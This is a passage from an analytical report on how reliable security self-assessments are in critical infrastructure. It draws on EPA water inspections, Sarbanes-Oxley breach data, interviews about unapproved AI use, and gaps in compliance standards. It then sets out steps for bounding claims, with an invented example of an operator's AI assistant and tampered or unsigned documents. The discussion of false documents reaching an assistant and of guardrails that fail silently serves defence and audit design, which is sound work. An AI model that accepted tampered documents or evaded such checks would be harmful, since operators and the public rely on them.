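Inspectors then began to check what utilities had certified. EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reported that over 70% of the water systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. Some risk assessments and emergency plans lacked whole sections. On site, inspectors found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. In 2019, a former employee of a Kansas water system used credentials that nobody had revoked to log in remotely and threatened the safety of the drinking water, according to EPA OIG.

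The 70% counts systems that broke the law's requirements on assessments and plans. A missing section in a document is enough to break them, so the figure doesn't show how many systems had critical vulnerabilities. When EPA (2024) publicised the alert, it wrote that "some of those systems" had such vulnerabilities but gave no number.

The 70% may also include utilities that never certified, because failing to certify is itself a violation. In April 2024, for example, EPA ordered the water department in Westerly, Rhode Island, to certify its emergency plan after it had failed to do so. Such utilities made no statement that could be wrong, so 70% is not the share of certificates that were false. If the inspected systems resembled all the others, and 19% of them had still not certified, then at least 51% of the inspected systems would have certified and broken the requirements anyway. But inspectors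 may well have gone first to utilities that had not certified, in which case the true figure would be lower.

EPA did not publish the number of systems behind the 70%, or how it chose them. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* web page reports that 206 on-site inspections in the 2024 fiscal year covered the duty to assess risks, and describes the agency's cyber inspections as increasingly targeted. Those inspections covered about 2% of the systems with the duty. If 70% of the 206 were in violation, inspectors found about 144 violators. Those could be all the violators in the country, which would put the national violation rate at 1.5%. If inspectors instead happened to visit nearly all of the compliant systems, the rate could be as high as 99%. Neither extreme is plausible, but only a random sample or a published selection method would narrow the range much.

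The inspections show that utilities could have basic weaknesses even where they had a certificate on file. They also show that direct checks are useful, because a risk assessment can be read for missing sections, but someone has to try a default password or look at the settings to find out whether it still works.

### Managers, auditors and later breaches

So far, "wrong" has meant that an outside assessor disagreed with an organisation's own rating. The assessor might be wrong too, so a better test of both would be whether their assessments predict which organisations attackers later break into.

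The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 provides data for such a test. Under section 302, managers of listed companies report whether their internal controls are effective. Under section 404, companies review their controls over financial reporting with outside auditors, who give an opinion. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) matched 58,937 such reports from 3,398 companies from 2005 to 2015 with a public list of security breaches, 213 of which had occurred at 184 of these companies.

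Managers often rate their companies' controls more favorably on their own than when auditors are involved. Westland cites earlier research in which 90% of companies with ineffective controls under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had reported effective controls under section 302 for the same period. In another study he cites, outside auditors detected about three quarters of the control deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed. These findings suggest that outside checks can catch problems that self-assessments miss, though they concern accounting controls in general and not only computer security.

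Westland's data offer some support for the idea that admissions are stronger evidence than assurances. In his model for automated systems, a manager's admission of a "material weakness" lowered the predicted chance of an "effective" verdict under section 404 by about 81 percentage points, while an assurance that controls were effective raised it by only about 16. But managers who admit a material weakness will rarely call the same controls effective, so the model can't fully separate the effects of the two answers. The effect of admissions also changed sign when Westland added up each company's reports over the whole period. And his list of variables defines the "effective" verdict as management's own assertion, so the comparison may partly be between different statements by the same managers.

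Westland concludes that both kinds of statement contain information about breaches, and that section 404 reports are three times as informative as managers' reports. His results do not bear this out. The claim comes from a model of how many days pass before a company's next breach:

| Statement that controls are effective | Change in days to next breach, as the model estimated it | 95% interval | Change as Westland reports it |
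|---|---|---|---|
| Managers (section 302) | −59 | −279 to +161 | +59 |
| With outside auditors (section 404) | −175 | −410 to +60 | +175 |

Both intervals, calculated here from Westland's standard errors, include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The signs in his summary are also the reverse of those in his regression results. Taken literally, the regression would mean that companies with effective controls suffer their next breach sooner. The model explains 0.66% of the variation in the time between breaches, or about two thirds of one per cent. Westland reports this in the text as "around 2/3" and takes it as strong support for the model.

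The percentages in his abstract have a similar problem. According to the abstract, auditors had given adverse verdicts in 100% of payment-card breaches and favourable ones in 88% of breaches involving portable devices. These figures match the regression coefficients for those two kinds of breach, −0.995 and 0.877, but such coefficients are not shares of cases. The portable-device coefficient is not statistically significant. The payment-card coefficient is, but the list contained only 12 payment-card breaches, and a study that tests eight kinds of breach with several variables each can easily produce one such result by chance.

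Neither statement had a significant effect on hacking and malware, which matter most for infrastructure. Westland's models, which also included audit fees, explained less than 5% of the variation, and he acknowledges that the reports contain little useful information about such attacks.

Westland's most informative comparison may be a simpler one, between the statements of companies that had a reported breach and those of companies that did not. For claims of effective controls under either section, the 95% intervals exclude a difference of more than three percentage points between the two groups. Because most companies claim effective controls, a difference this small puts the likelihood ratio for such a claim close to 1.

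There are good reasons not to generalise from this. Westland cites an estimate that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public, so many companies in the "no breach" group had probably suffered one. Attackers also choose some targets for their value, regardless of how good the targets' controls are. And the law covers the reliability of a company's accounts, so a company can have sound financial controls and a badly protected network. A utility's attestation about its AI assistant would at least cover the relevant system. The study therefore does not show that outside auditors predict breaches better than managers do, though a more relevant audit might.

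Westland cites work by Rice and Weber on companies that had to correct their accounts. They found no evidence that managers or auditors were more likely to face penalties if they had failed to report weak controls. Lawsuits and changes of management were more likely if the company had reported the weakness before the correction. If operators of AI systems expect the same treatment, those that know about problems have a reason not to report them.

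### How common the errors are

MORSECORP's score shows that a self-assessment can be wrong by most of the scale's range, but not how many contractors' scores are wrong. The case became public because a whistleblower sued and the government thought the claim worth pursuing, and both are unlikely when a score is off by only two points. Enforcement cases will therefore consist mainly of large errors, however accurate the typical contractor's score is.

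Targeted audits have a milder form of the same problem. An agency with few inspectors, such as EPA, should send them where it expects trouble. But the better it chooses those sites, the less useful its violation rate is for estimating the rate elsewhere.

Random selection would fix this at modest cost. If a regulator drew 100 signed attestations at random, checked them all and found 30 wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 21% to 40%. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the regulator would also need to check some organisations that had declined to sign or admitted a shortfall. Checking only the signers doesn't show whether they are more likely to be secure than these other organisations. ANAO's follow-up audit has this limitation, because its verdicts on accuracy cover only agencies that had claimed success.

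ANAO's auditors, MORSECORP's consultant and EPA's inspectors compared controls and documents with a list of requirements, and none of them reported trying to break in. The errors they found are therefore best read as a minimum, except where only a record was missing.

Self-assessments of AI security would probably be less accurate than these, although nobody in these cases tested that. The Australian agencies made mistakes in assessing measures that had been compulsory for years and that an auditor could verify from settings and logs. A utility that rates its assistant's resistance to prompt injection has much less evidence. It may not have tried any attacks, and there is no agreed number of failed attacks that would justify a "yes".

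## Interviews, surveys and document reviews

A checklist audit can find faults only in what is on the checklist. Researchers have interviewed the people who run infrastructure and read security standards line by line to learn what the checklist leaves out. These studies don't involve attacking any systems, but they can reveal AI tools that an operator doesn't know it has and dangers that remain even when an operator follows every rule.

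### AI tools that nobody approved

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 people from 27 Australian infrastructure organisations about unapproved AI use, known as shadow AI. CSIRO researchers held the interviews between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. Twenty-five of the participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital, data and AI work, and only one worked in security and risk.

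People at 26 of the 27 organisations said staff used unapproved AI. They mostly described office work such as drafting reports, looking up regulations and writing code, most often with ChatGPT. Staff had also uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to public tools. At one organisation, software that monitors data leaving the network had raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. The researchers learned of these alerts from a participant, not from the logs, and some may have been false alarms.

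The participants had little to gain from making these admissions, although anonymity meant they also risked little. It is therefore reasonable to believe that nearly all of these organisations had some unapproved AI. The extent of its use is far less clear. One participant estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it, but the study did not measure use by individual employees.

None of the participants reported unapproved AI agents, and several firmly ruled them out, but these assurances deserve more doubt. One participant said that colleagues had been building their own systems to feed documents to a language model, and that management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Agents could stay hidden in the same way. The one organisation that reported no unapproved AI of any kind credited its early decision to block such tools. Participants elsewhere warned that blocking can push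 people to use AI on their own phones, where their employer can't see it.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, which reflect what an organisation can see of itself and how it prefers to describe its risks. Senior staff may also miss what happens on the front line. The team recruited through professional networks in three sectors and does not claim a statistically representative sample. The result of 26 out of 27 therefore doesn't mean that 96% of Australian operators have shadow AI, but it makes an operator's claim to have a complete list of its AI tools hard to accept without further evidence.

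### What a penetration test would miss

Interviews can reveal uses of AI that security testing misses. Suppose a transmission operator hires testers to attack its AI assistant, and the agreed scope covers the assistant, its document store and the surrounding network. Meanwhile, an engineer copies notes on the grid's layout into a public chatbot on a personal phone. The testers have no reason to look for this, since the phone and the chatbot are not on any list of the operator's systems, and they have no permission to attack either one. Their report could be accurate about everything in scope and still omit the leak, which an interviewer can discover by asking the engineer.

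Approved software can also contain AI that the organisation doesn't know about. Participants told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors switch on AI features in products the organisation already uses, and that upgrade notices may mention AI only in small print. One complained that vendors change the underlying model whenever they like. As a result, an inventory can list a product without its AI feature, or list a feature whose current version nobody has assessed.

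A test can also miss a problem even when it covers the right system. One participant worried that an AI tool could work out a colleague's pay from data that an employee was allowed to see. A tester who tried to open the payroll records would find that the access controls worked, but the tool could still disclose the colleague's pay without bypassing them.

A red team might find such tools by chance, for instance by breaking into an employee's account and seeing a chatbot history. Interviews can reveal that a tool exists, but not what an attacker could do with it. It probably makes sense to interview staff first and then use their answers to set the scope of the test.

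Some of the study's conclusions go beyond what participants said. Only one participant warned that an insider could deliberately copy customer data out through a chatbot. The researchers inferred that the same could happen at several other organisations because they did not monitor or block public AI tools. They also called shadow AI a "high-plausibility channel" for data to leave. The warning is reasonable, but the participants who described leaks said the staff involved had meant no harm.

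The study's central idea, "assurance erosion", is also an inference. It is the idea that an organisation may appear to comply with the rules while losing the records it would need to prove compliance, because informal AI use leaves little trace. Participants did describe AI use as informal and poorly documented. To confirm the rest of the idea, someone would have to sample engineering documents or decisions and try to establish what part AI had played in each.

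### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

An operator that knows about all its systems and follows the relevant standard exactly can still be insecure if the standard has gaps. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such gaps in three US standards. Two cover the protection of federal tax information and payment-card data, and the third, CIP 007-6, covers how operators of the North American bulk power grid manage the security of their systems. For each line of each standard, they asked what could go wrong at an organisation that did exactly what the standard required and nothing more.

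This is a harsh way to read a document, and NIST told the team that compliance programmes were never meant to be checklists. But all four experts the team consulted had seen auditors use the standards exactly this way.

At least three researchers read each standard independently. They logged every phrase that looked dangerous, compared notes, and dropped any problem on which they could not all agree. That left 148:

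| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Problems experts checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid (CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

In the grid standard, 20 of the 21 problems were instructions that lacked details operators needed to follow them safely. For example, the standard requires operators to install security updates, but the researchers found no rule that they must first try an update on a test system. A faulty update could therefore cause an outage at a plant that had followed the rules. The standard also requires operators to keep event logs for only 90 days, although skilled intruders can stay hidden in a network for years. Seven problems involved vague terms such as "when feasible",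 and none of the 21 passages specified who was responsible for the task.

The researchers rated each problem's likelihood from "unlikely" to "frequent" and its severity from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They combined the two ratings using a risk matrix adapted from a US Army manual, which put 3 problems at extremely high risk, 25 at high, 60 at moderate and 60 at low. These risk levels are professional judgements based on the wording of the standards, not on counts of how often attackers had exploited each gap.

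The totals are also a poor way to rank the standards. Stevens and colleagues judged the grid standard the strongest of the three, both "qualitatively and quantitatively". It has the fewest problems, but it is also by far the shortest. It has about 27 problems per 100 requirements, compared with 26 for the tax standard and 5 for the card standard. Requirements vary in length and importance, so these rates don't rank the standards reliably either.

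### Where the experts disagreed

Stevens and colleagues then asked four outside experts to check 49 of the 148 problems. Two worked for New York City's cyber defence agency and reviewed the tax standard. One came from an organisation that belongs to the card industry's standards council. The fourth had helped write many of the grid standards. An expert rated a problem "confirmed" if they had seen it cause security concerns or could see its effects in a working environment, and "plausible" if they had not seen this but thought it could happen elsewhere.

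The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they checked, including 35 of the 40 in the tax and card standards but only one of the nine in the grid standard, the 90-day limit on logs. The review is therefore good evidence that the grid standard permits certain weaknesses, but weak evidence that operators have suffered from them. Only one expert checked the grid problems, so the difference between the standards may partly reflect that person's experience.

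The experts also agreed less with the researchers' highest risk ratings than the total suggests. Of the three problems the researchers rated extremely high, the experts confirmed one, called one plausible and rejected one. The plausible one was the missing rule about testing updates on the grid. The rejected one was the researchers' concern that background checks could miss people with a record of mishandling data. The New York experts replied that it was standard practice to gather records from the places where a person had lived and worked.

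That reply doesn't fully answer the question, because the survey asked what would happen if an organisation followed the standard "as written and nothing else", and New York was doing more than the standard required. One of the New York experts and the grid expert said they found it hard to set aside what they knew about other safeguards. A rejection may therefore show that a particular organisation had closed the gap itself, while the standard still allows others to leave it open.

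The experts and the researchers also rated some risks differently. The tax and grid experts rated the problems as less likely to cause trouble than the researchers did, but about equally severe. The card expert agreed with the researchers about likelihood but rated the problems as more severe, because breaches of card data cost so much. All of these people had years of experience, so their disagreement is a good reason to be cautious about a risk label from a single team.

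Stevens and colleagues treat the confirmations as a lower bound because the experts worked with the standards every day and had reason to play down the faults, and because the survey did not ask for problems the researchers had missed. The grid expert volunteered one anyway: smaller power facilities have to meet fewer requirements, so an attacker could use public information to find out which facilities probably lack a given control. The 73% confirmation rate can't be applied to all 148 problems, however, because the team deliberately sent the experts most of the high-risk ones.

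The team read editions from 2014 and 2016, and none of the problems it describes concerns AI. The card industry has since extended its rules beyond the part of the network that holds card data, as the team had recommended. The team's method applies to AI better than its counts do. A reader could take a rule such as "review significant changes to the model" and ask who decides which changes are significant and what happens when the vendor changes the model without telling anyone.

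### What grid professionals say about audits

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) examines how people in the US power industry work with the same family of standards, which has been mandatory since 2008. It draws on interviews with 22 professionals between May and July 2024. Most had implemented the standards at a utility, and others had audited utilities, advised them or helped draft the rules. All 22 said the standards give the industry a security baseline.

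All 22 also said that collecting evidence for an audit takes a lot of time. One thought a company had spent about 2,000 hours on it. Sixteen said some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the effort exceeds the security benefit. These are opinions, mostly from people who bear the burden of audits. The study did not measure security before and after an audit, so it can't show whether they are right.

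Nine participants described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers. One consultant plays a mean auditor and then a very friendly one, because the friendly one gets people to talk about things they shouldn't. If this is common, interviews partly measure how well staff have rehearsed. Secure and insecure utilities can both rehearse, which would push the likelihood ratio of a good interview towards 1. Rehearsal has less effect on evidence from settings and logs. But a rehearsal could also lead a utility to find and fix a real fault. Sahin and colleagues overlook this benefit when they describe mock audits as a burden "without direct security benefit".

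Sixteen of the 22 interviewees said that some auditors come from office IT and don't understand operational technology (OT), so utilities spend audit time teaching them the basics. An audit of an AI assistant in a control room would also require knowledge of AI. The interviews did not cover this, but people who know all three fields are probably scarce.

AI would also make the slow revision of rules a bigger problem. Sixteen participants said detailed rules can lead to insecure practice if nobody updates them often enough. One example was the password rule, which demands a mix of character types and so excludes the long, simple passphrases that security specialists now prefer. Another participant said a new standard can take two to four years to come into force. A vendor could replace the model behind an assistant several times in that time. Rules that state only the desired outcome would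 go out of date more slowly, but six participants said such rules lead to long arguments with auditors about what counts as meeting them.

Eight of the 22 interview participants said that utilities hesitate to report incidents because they don't trust the regulators or don't know what will follow. One said that punishing small faults makes people want to hide what they are doing. The grid expert who advised Stevens and colleagues had made a similar complaint. He said that utilities face fines even for weaknesses they report themselves, so taking extra precautions may only uncover more violations. He wanted to abolish fines for self-reported faults. Yet 17 of the 22 interview participants thought that fines were essential, and 12 thought that current penalties were too weak to deter everyone. Regulators could address both concerns by punishing concealment harshly and going easy on faults that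 utilities find and report.

All these counts have limitations. The interviewer tailored the questions to each person's experience, so a participant who didn't mention a problem may never have had reason to discuss it. Nineteen of the 22 participants had worked on complying with the standards, including seven of the eight who had worked as auditors. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that this may skew the findings, which they call "illustrative rather than representative". Their two coders agreed closely when they labelled the answers (a score of 0.91), but this shows only that they understood the answers in the same way, not that the answers were correct.

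The study also contains a small error that others may repeat. It gives 49 as the number of problems that Stevens and colleagues confirmed with industry experts, but the experts checked 49 problems and confirmed 36.

### Research conditions and working plants

In August 2026, Thapa and colleagues asked whether published research on how well AI assistants withstand attack fits the conditions in which infrastructure operators work. They searched academic databases and major conferences for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, and added government reports, industry papers and policy documents. Each source had to concern infrastructure or a comparable safety-critical setting, involve AI, and offer evidence on at least one of 50 questions the team had written. The team screened 250 records and kept 226.

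The 50 questions fall into five groups of ten, and the team later merged them into 21 categories. A source could count towards more than one group:

| Subject of the questions | Sources |
|---|---|
| New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Ways in through data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Failures that spread from one system to another | 23 |
| Loss of effective human control | 40 |
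| Organisations' capacity to respond | 35 |

The counts show what people have written about, not how often anything happens. Only about a tenth of the sources deal with failures that spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues say this is because such failures are hard to observe, and warn that they could still be among the most damaging.

According to the review, much AI-security research relies on repeatable offline experiments in which the researchers know the system's boundaries and limit the attacker's abilities. Many proposed defences also need full access to the model or frequent retraining. Operators often lack that access because the vendor controls the model and doesn't let them inspect it. Their plants also run continuously, contain old equipment and leave little time for testing. A defence that raises many false alarms may be tolerable in a laboratory but useless in a control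 room, where each alarm takes up an engineer's attention.

Studies of attack detection usually report how accurate or fast the detector is, but Thapa and colleagues argue that operators need to know how long it takes from the first unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. Suppose a detector flags a false vendor advisory within a second, but the control room needs 40 minutes to confirm the alarm, find out who may switch off the assistant and get that person's approval. The detector would score well in a laboratory, but the assistant could still give bad advice for those 40 minutes.

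The mismatch is plausible, but the review supports some parts of it better than others. Much of the evidence about operating conditions comes from practitioners, standards and policy documents, which Thapa and colleagues accept as evidence that the constraints exist but not as proof of how a particular attack or defence would perform. They also argue that the mismatch must be structural because it appears in all five groups of questions, but this adds little support because they chose the groups themselves and then described a gap for each. They acknowledge that their framework may favour findings that fit it.

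All five people who wrote the review also worked on the interview study of shadow AI. Both papers describe unapproved AI as a serious route for sensitive data to leave an organisation, but these are not two independent findings, because largely the same people interpreted the evidence. The evidence itself does differ, since the interviews add testimony from 27 organisations while the review draws on earlier publications.

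## How a study without live testing can limit its conclusions

Few operators will let outsiders attack a running control room, so outside researchers will probably keep studying AI in infrastructure mainly through interviews and documents. They can still reach exact conclusions from these alone by following five steps. The second step comes from research on auditing and the third from econometrics, the branch of economics that draws inferences from data.

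### Step 1: fix the claim

Suppose a researcher asks 100 transmission operators in June 2026 whether they have installed software that checks the digital signatures on their AI assistants' documents, and 80 attest that they have. The researcher can accurately write, "In June 2026, 80 of 100 operators reported that they had installed signature checks." This sentence gives the date, the control and the source, and the word "reported" limits the claim to what the operators said. "Signature checks protect 80 operators" would go beyond the evidence, because nobody has observed how the checks perform under attack.

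A sentence this narrow may not be much use to a regulator, who wants to know what operators have installed rather than what they say. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) similarly criticises economists who can't credibly estimate the quantity that matters for policy and so estimate a different one. He quotes the statistician John Tukey, who preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one.

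A study that only counted attestations would make the same mistake. The researcher should therefore write down what the study can establish exactly (how many operators attest to having the check) and what the regulator wants to know (how many have it). Step 3 gives an approximate answer to the regulator's question.

### Step 2: declare the scope of every record

Each piece of evidence needs a note of what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for three entries for every record on which an auditor's conclusion depends:

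- whether the observation finished
- which population the record came from
- what the observer left out, with a reason for each kind of omission

They adopted this rule from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and had measured the problem in its own records. Certisyn kept a register of 3,413 public addresses, which it had read 4,734 times in total. It calculated a digest of what it received, a short code that anyone can recompute from a file later to check whether the contents have changed. But its software stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes (about 8 megabytes). At 74 addresses it had received exactly that many bytes, almost certainly because the files were longer. At another eight, the software had cut off compressed files at the same limit. Certisyn excluded all 82 because the readings might be partial.

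If a digest covers only the first 8 megabytes of a file, someone could rewrite the rest and the digest would still match. This is true even if the digest carries a valid signature and an outside witness confirms that nobody has altered it since it was made. Better protection against tampering wouldn't help, because nobody has tampered with the record.

Certisyn also found that 294 of the 298 pages whose digests had changed were exactly as long as before. A monitor that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change, even if it had read each page in full. Researchers therefore need to note both what a monitor compared and how much of each page it read.

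Certisyn evaluated itself, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, and the records were not AI audit files, so these figures don't show how often audit evidence is incomplete. The rule doesn't depend on that frequency, because a single cut-off file with a valid digest shows that a record can be intact without being complete.

When a record has no declared scope, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow conclusions only about the part that someone observed, because "unknown scope is not coverage". They also want the final report to state what share of the important records have a declared scope.

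The same three entries work for interviews. A researcher might note that an interview covered every question in 50 minutes, that the participant was one of twelve security managers who had accepted an invitation, and that the company's lawyers had ruled out questions about open investigations. A reader could then see that the interview can't support the statement "the operator has had no incidents".

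### Step 3: give a range

Manski summarises empirical research as "assumptions + data → conclusions". Researchers have traditionally added assumptions until only one answer was left. Manski helped to develop an alternative called partial identification, in which researchers work out every answer that the data and their stated assumptions allow, then show how each further assumption narrows the range.

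Suppose that a rule requires signature checks, and that 80 of the 100 operators attest that they comply.

| What the researcher assumes | Fewest compliant operators | Most compliant operators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| The 20 operators that did not attest are non-compliant | 0 | 80 |
| Those 20 are non-compliant, and 20% to 75% of the attestations would fail a check | 20 | 64 |
| Those 20 are non-compliant, and exactly half of the attestations would fail a check | 40 | 40 |

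Without assumptions, the attestations don't narrow the number of compliant operators, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100. All 80 attestations could be false, and the other 20 operators could have installed the check without signing anything. Assuming that those 20 are non-compliant only lowers the maximum to 80. That assumption is reasonable if an operator loses something by not signing, but it fails if a compliant operator doesn't sign because its lawyer is cautious.

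The estimated number of compliant operators depends mostly on the assumed share of false attestations. If 75% would fail a check, 20 of the 80 operators are compliant, and if 20% would fail, 64 are. Assuming that exactly half would fail produces a single number that looks more scientific, but nothing in the data supports that assumption. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

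To see how much each assumption matters, let $a$ be the share of operators that attest, $e$ the share of attestations that are false, and $u$ the share of the remaining operators that comply anyway. The share of all operators that comply is

$$C = a(1-e) + (1-a)u$$

If $e$ could be as low as 20% or as high as 75%, the range is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 wide, or 44 operators. If $u$ were also completely unknown, the range would widen by 20 operators, to 20–84. A researcher with time for only a few checks should therefore check operators that attested.

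Asking more operators would not narrow the range. If 800 of 1,000 attested, the same assumptions would allow between 200 and 640 compliant operators, the same percentages as before. A larger sample would not average out the errors either. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes errors that are independent of the true values from errors that may depend on them. False claims of compliance depend on the true values, because only a non-compliant operator can make one.

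Setting limits for $e$ requires evidence. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, cite research that found misreporting rates of 23% and 50% in two US surveys that asked about food stamps, so it would be unwise to borrow a single error rate from an earlier study. The Australian audits described earlier gave an interval of about 12% to 88%. If the operators resembled those agencies, between 10 and 70 operators would be compliant.

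An assumption can also be useful without containing a number. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) tried to estimate what share of people in Illinois had caught the virus by 6 April 2020, when only about 0.5% of the population had been tested. With no assumption about untested people, the range of possible infection rates was over 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since a test usually required symptoms or contact with a known case. Together with limits on the accuracy of the tests, this put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. That range is still wide, but critics can see which assumption to dispute.

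The same assumption narrows the range from the US water inspections, which on their own show only that the national violation rate is between about 1.5% and 99%. If the inspectors chose systems at least as likely as the rest to be in violation, the upper limit falls to the 70% they found. The assumption seems reasonable for targeted inspections.

Mondal and Wang also describe a way to narrow a range by varying something that affects how truthfully people answer but not the truth itself, such as whether they are interviewed face to face or contacted by email. A regulator could send every operator the same form and warn a random half that an inspector will compare their answers with the configuration files. Suppose 80% of the unwarned operators attest, but only 60% of the warned ones. If no compliant operator declines to attest, the true compliance rate is at most about 60% in both groups,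 because random selection makes them alike apart from chance. The true rate could be higher if the warning frightens some compliant operators into not signing.

A regulator can act on a range of estimates, although some researchers think only a single estimate is useful. Suppose that inspecting every operator would cost $50 million and fix all the faults, and that each non-compliant operator would otherwise cause $1 million of damage. Between 36 and 80 operators are non-compliant. Inspecting would waste $14 million if the number were 36, while doing nothing would waste $30 million if it were 80. Manski favours the option with the smaller worst-case waste, which here is inspecting.

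### Step 4: look for evidence that could contradict the reports

Collecting more attestations can't show whether the share that are false lies between 20% and 75%. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that data cannot refute an assumption that is only about unobserved cases. The researcher needs another kind of evidence, preferably from places where a false report would be detected.

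Configuration files may show that someone has switched the signature check off. But they contain the settings someone chose, which may differ from those the software is using. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of AI guardrails that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning.

Incident records may describe a false document that reached the assistant despite the check. An empty record is much weaker evidence, because staff may not have noticed such a document. Supplier documents can contradict an operator's honest account. For example, release notes may show that an update resets the check to "off", or that the check never covered incident tickets.

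Interviews are more likely to reveal contradictions if the researcher talks separately to people in different roles about the same event. A security manager can describe the policy, but a control-room engineer may know that the night shift turns off a security check when it slows the AI assistant down. Such an admission deserves more weight than another assurance that staff follow the policy.

Even if the questionnaire, the configuration file, the incident record and the engineer all agree, they may not be four independent confirmations. The security manager may have filled in the questionnaire, exported the file, summarised the incidents and briefed the engineer before the interview, in which case one mistaken belief could account for all four. A dishonest operator could also make them agree on purpose, for instance by rewriting its own logs.

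Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to show how quickly agreement loses its value. If the errors of $n$ reviewers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the reviewers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Applied to sources of evidence, four with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent sources, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. A researcher will rarely know $\rho$ for an operator's documents, so the formula is better as a warning than as a way to score them.

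Evidence from outside the operator may still originate with the operator. A regulator's incident database may consist of reports that operators wrote, and a supplier's list of customers that use the check may come from a form those customers filled in. The researcher has to trace each source back to the person or machine that made the original observation. A supplier's server log of customers downloading new signature keys would be more useful than that form, because the supplier's own machine recorded each download.

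Suppose this log implies that between 30 and 70 of the 100 operators use the check. The attestations allowed between 20 and 64, so the two sources together leave 30 to 64. Manski gives a medical example in which the records of three clinicians put the survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If patients of all three have the same chance of survival, that chance must be between 50% and 60%. Leaving out the narrowest range, 40–70%, would not change this result.

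If the researcher instead inferred from the supplier's log that at most 15 operators use the check, the ranges would not overlap. The researcher would then know that at least one assumption is false, which they could not have learned from the attestations alone. More than 75% of the attestations might be false, or some operators might get their keys elsewhere.

### Step 5: name the test result that would overturn the conclusion

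The statement that 80 of 100 operators attested is about reports, so only a recount could overturn it, not an attack on their systems. Live testing could, however, overturn the estimate that 20 to 64 operators comply. An inspector could pick 20 of the 80 attesting operators at random and try to load a harmless unsigned document into each one's system. The estimate assumes that at least 16 of the 80 attestations are false. If so, the chance that a random 20 would include none of them is less than 1%. If all 20 operators' systems rejected the document, the upper limit of 64 would therefore probably be too low.

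For an individual assistant, the researcher could write: "A tester with an ordinary employee's account tries to add 50 unsigned documents to a copy of the system. If the assistant uses even one, the claim that it rejects unsigned documents is false." The researcher should decide in advance what access the tester has, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. Otherwise the operator can dismiss an unfavorable result as unrealistic.

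The wording of a claim determines which attacks would refute it. A false advisory with a valid vendor signature would refute "tampered documents cannot reach the assistant", but not "the assistant rejects unsigned documents".

The test should also include genuine documents, because a check that rejected everything would stop all 50 false ones. For the same reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors who have measured their detection rate to publish their false alarm rate with it.

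Some claims should be tested with a drill instead of an attack. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators keep a human fallback for high-risk actions and practice working in degraded conditions. An operator that says its engineers can manage without the assistant could test this by switching it off during an exercise. The claim fails if the engineers cannot restore supply within a time set beforehand.

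A sentence is probably too vague to publish if the author can't name any result that would count against it, as with "The operator has appropriate safeguards."

### Rewriting a claim about the assistant

Suppose that a draft study of the electricity operator contains the sentence "The operator's AI assistant is secure against tampered documents." The researcher has four pieces of evidence, all invented here:

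- The security manager's questionnaire, which states that the assistant checks signatures.
- A settings file from 12 May 2026. It shows the check switched on for engineering manuals and vendor advisories and off for incident tickets. The file breaks off before it reaches the notes on the grid's layout and the internal procedures.
- The supplier's release notes, according to which the software only warns about unsigned documents unless the operator selects "block". The settings file does not show which option the operator chose.
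- An interview with an engineer who remembers seeing such warnings beside documents that the assistant then used.

The corrected sentence is "The operator reports that its AI assistant checks signatures on documents." This is accurate but leaves out most of what the researcher knows.

To declare the scope, the researcher also states the date of the settings file and where the file breaks off. They can then say that the check covers two to four of the five document types. Assuming that the two unseen types resemble the three visible ones would give an estimate of 3.3. Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible outside ideal experiments, and here the problems might well have been in the missing part of the file.

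The release notes and the engineer's account contradict the impression that the check keeps unsigned documents out. The engineer works for the operator, but her account goes against the operator's interest, and the release notes come from the supplier. They don't prove that the assistant still uses unsigned documents, because she may be remembering an earlier version. After the researcher adds the missing test, the passage reads:

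The operator reports that its AI assistant checks signatures on documents. According to a partial settings file from May 2026, the check covers between two and four of the five document types. An engineer's account suggests that the assistant may use documents that fail the check, but nobody has tested this. If a test showed the assistant using an unsigned manual, it would show that the check does not block even the documents it covers.

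The revised sentence is less impressive than the original but more useful to a regulator, who can now ask for the rest of the file, find out whether the operator selected "block", and order one cheap test.

### When the headline still overclaims

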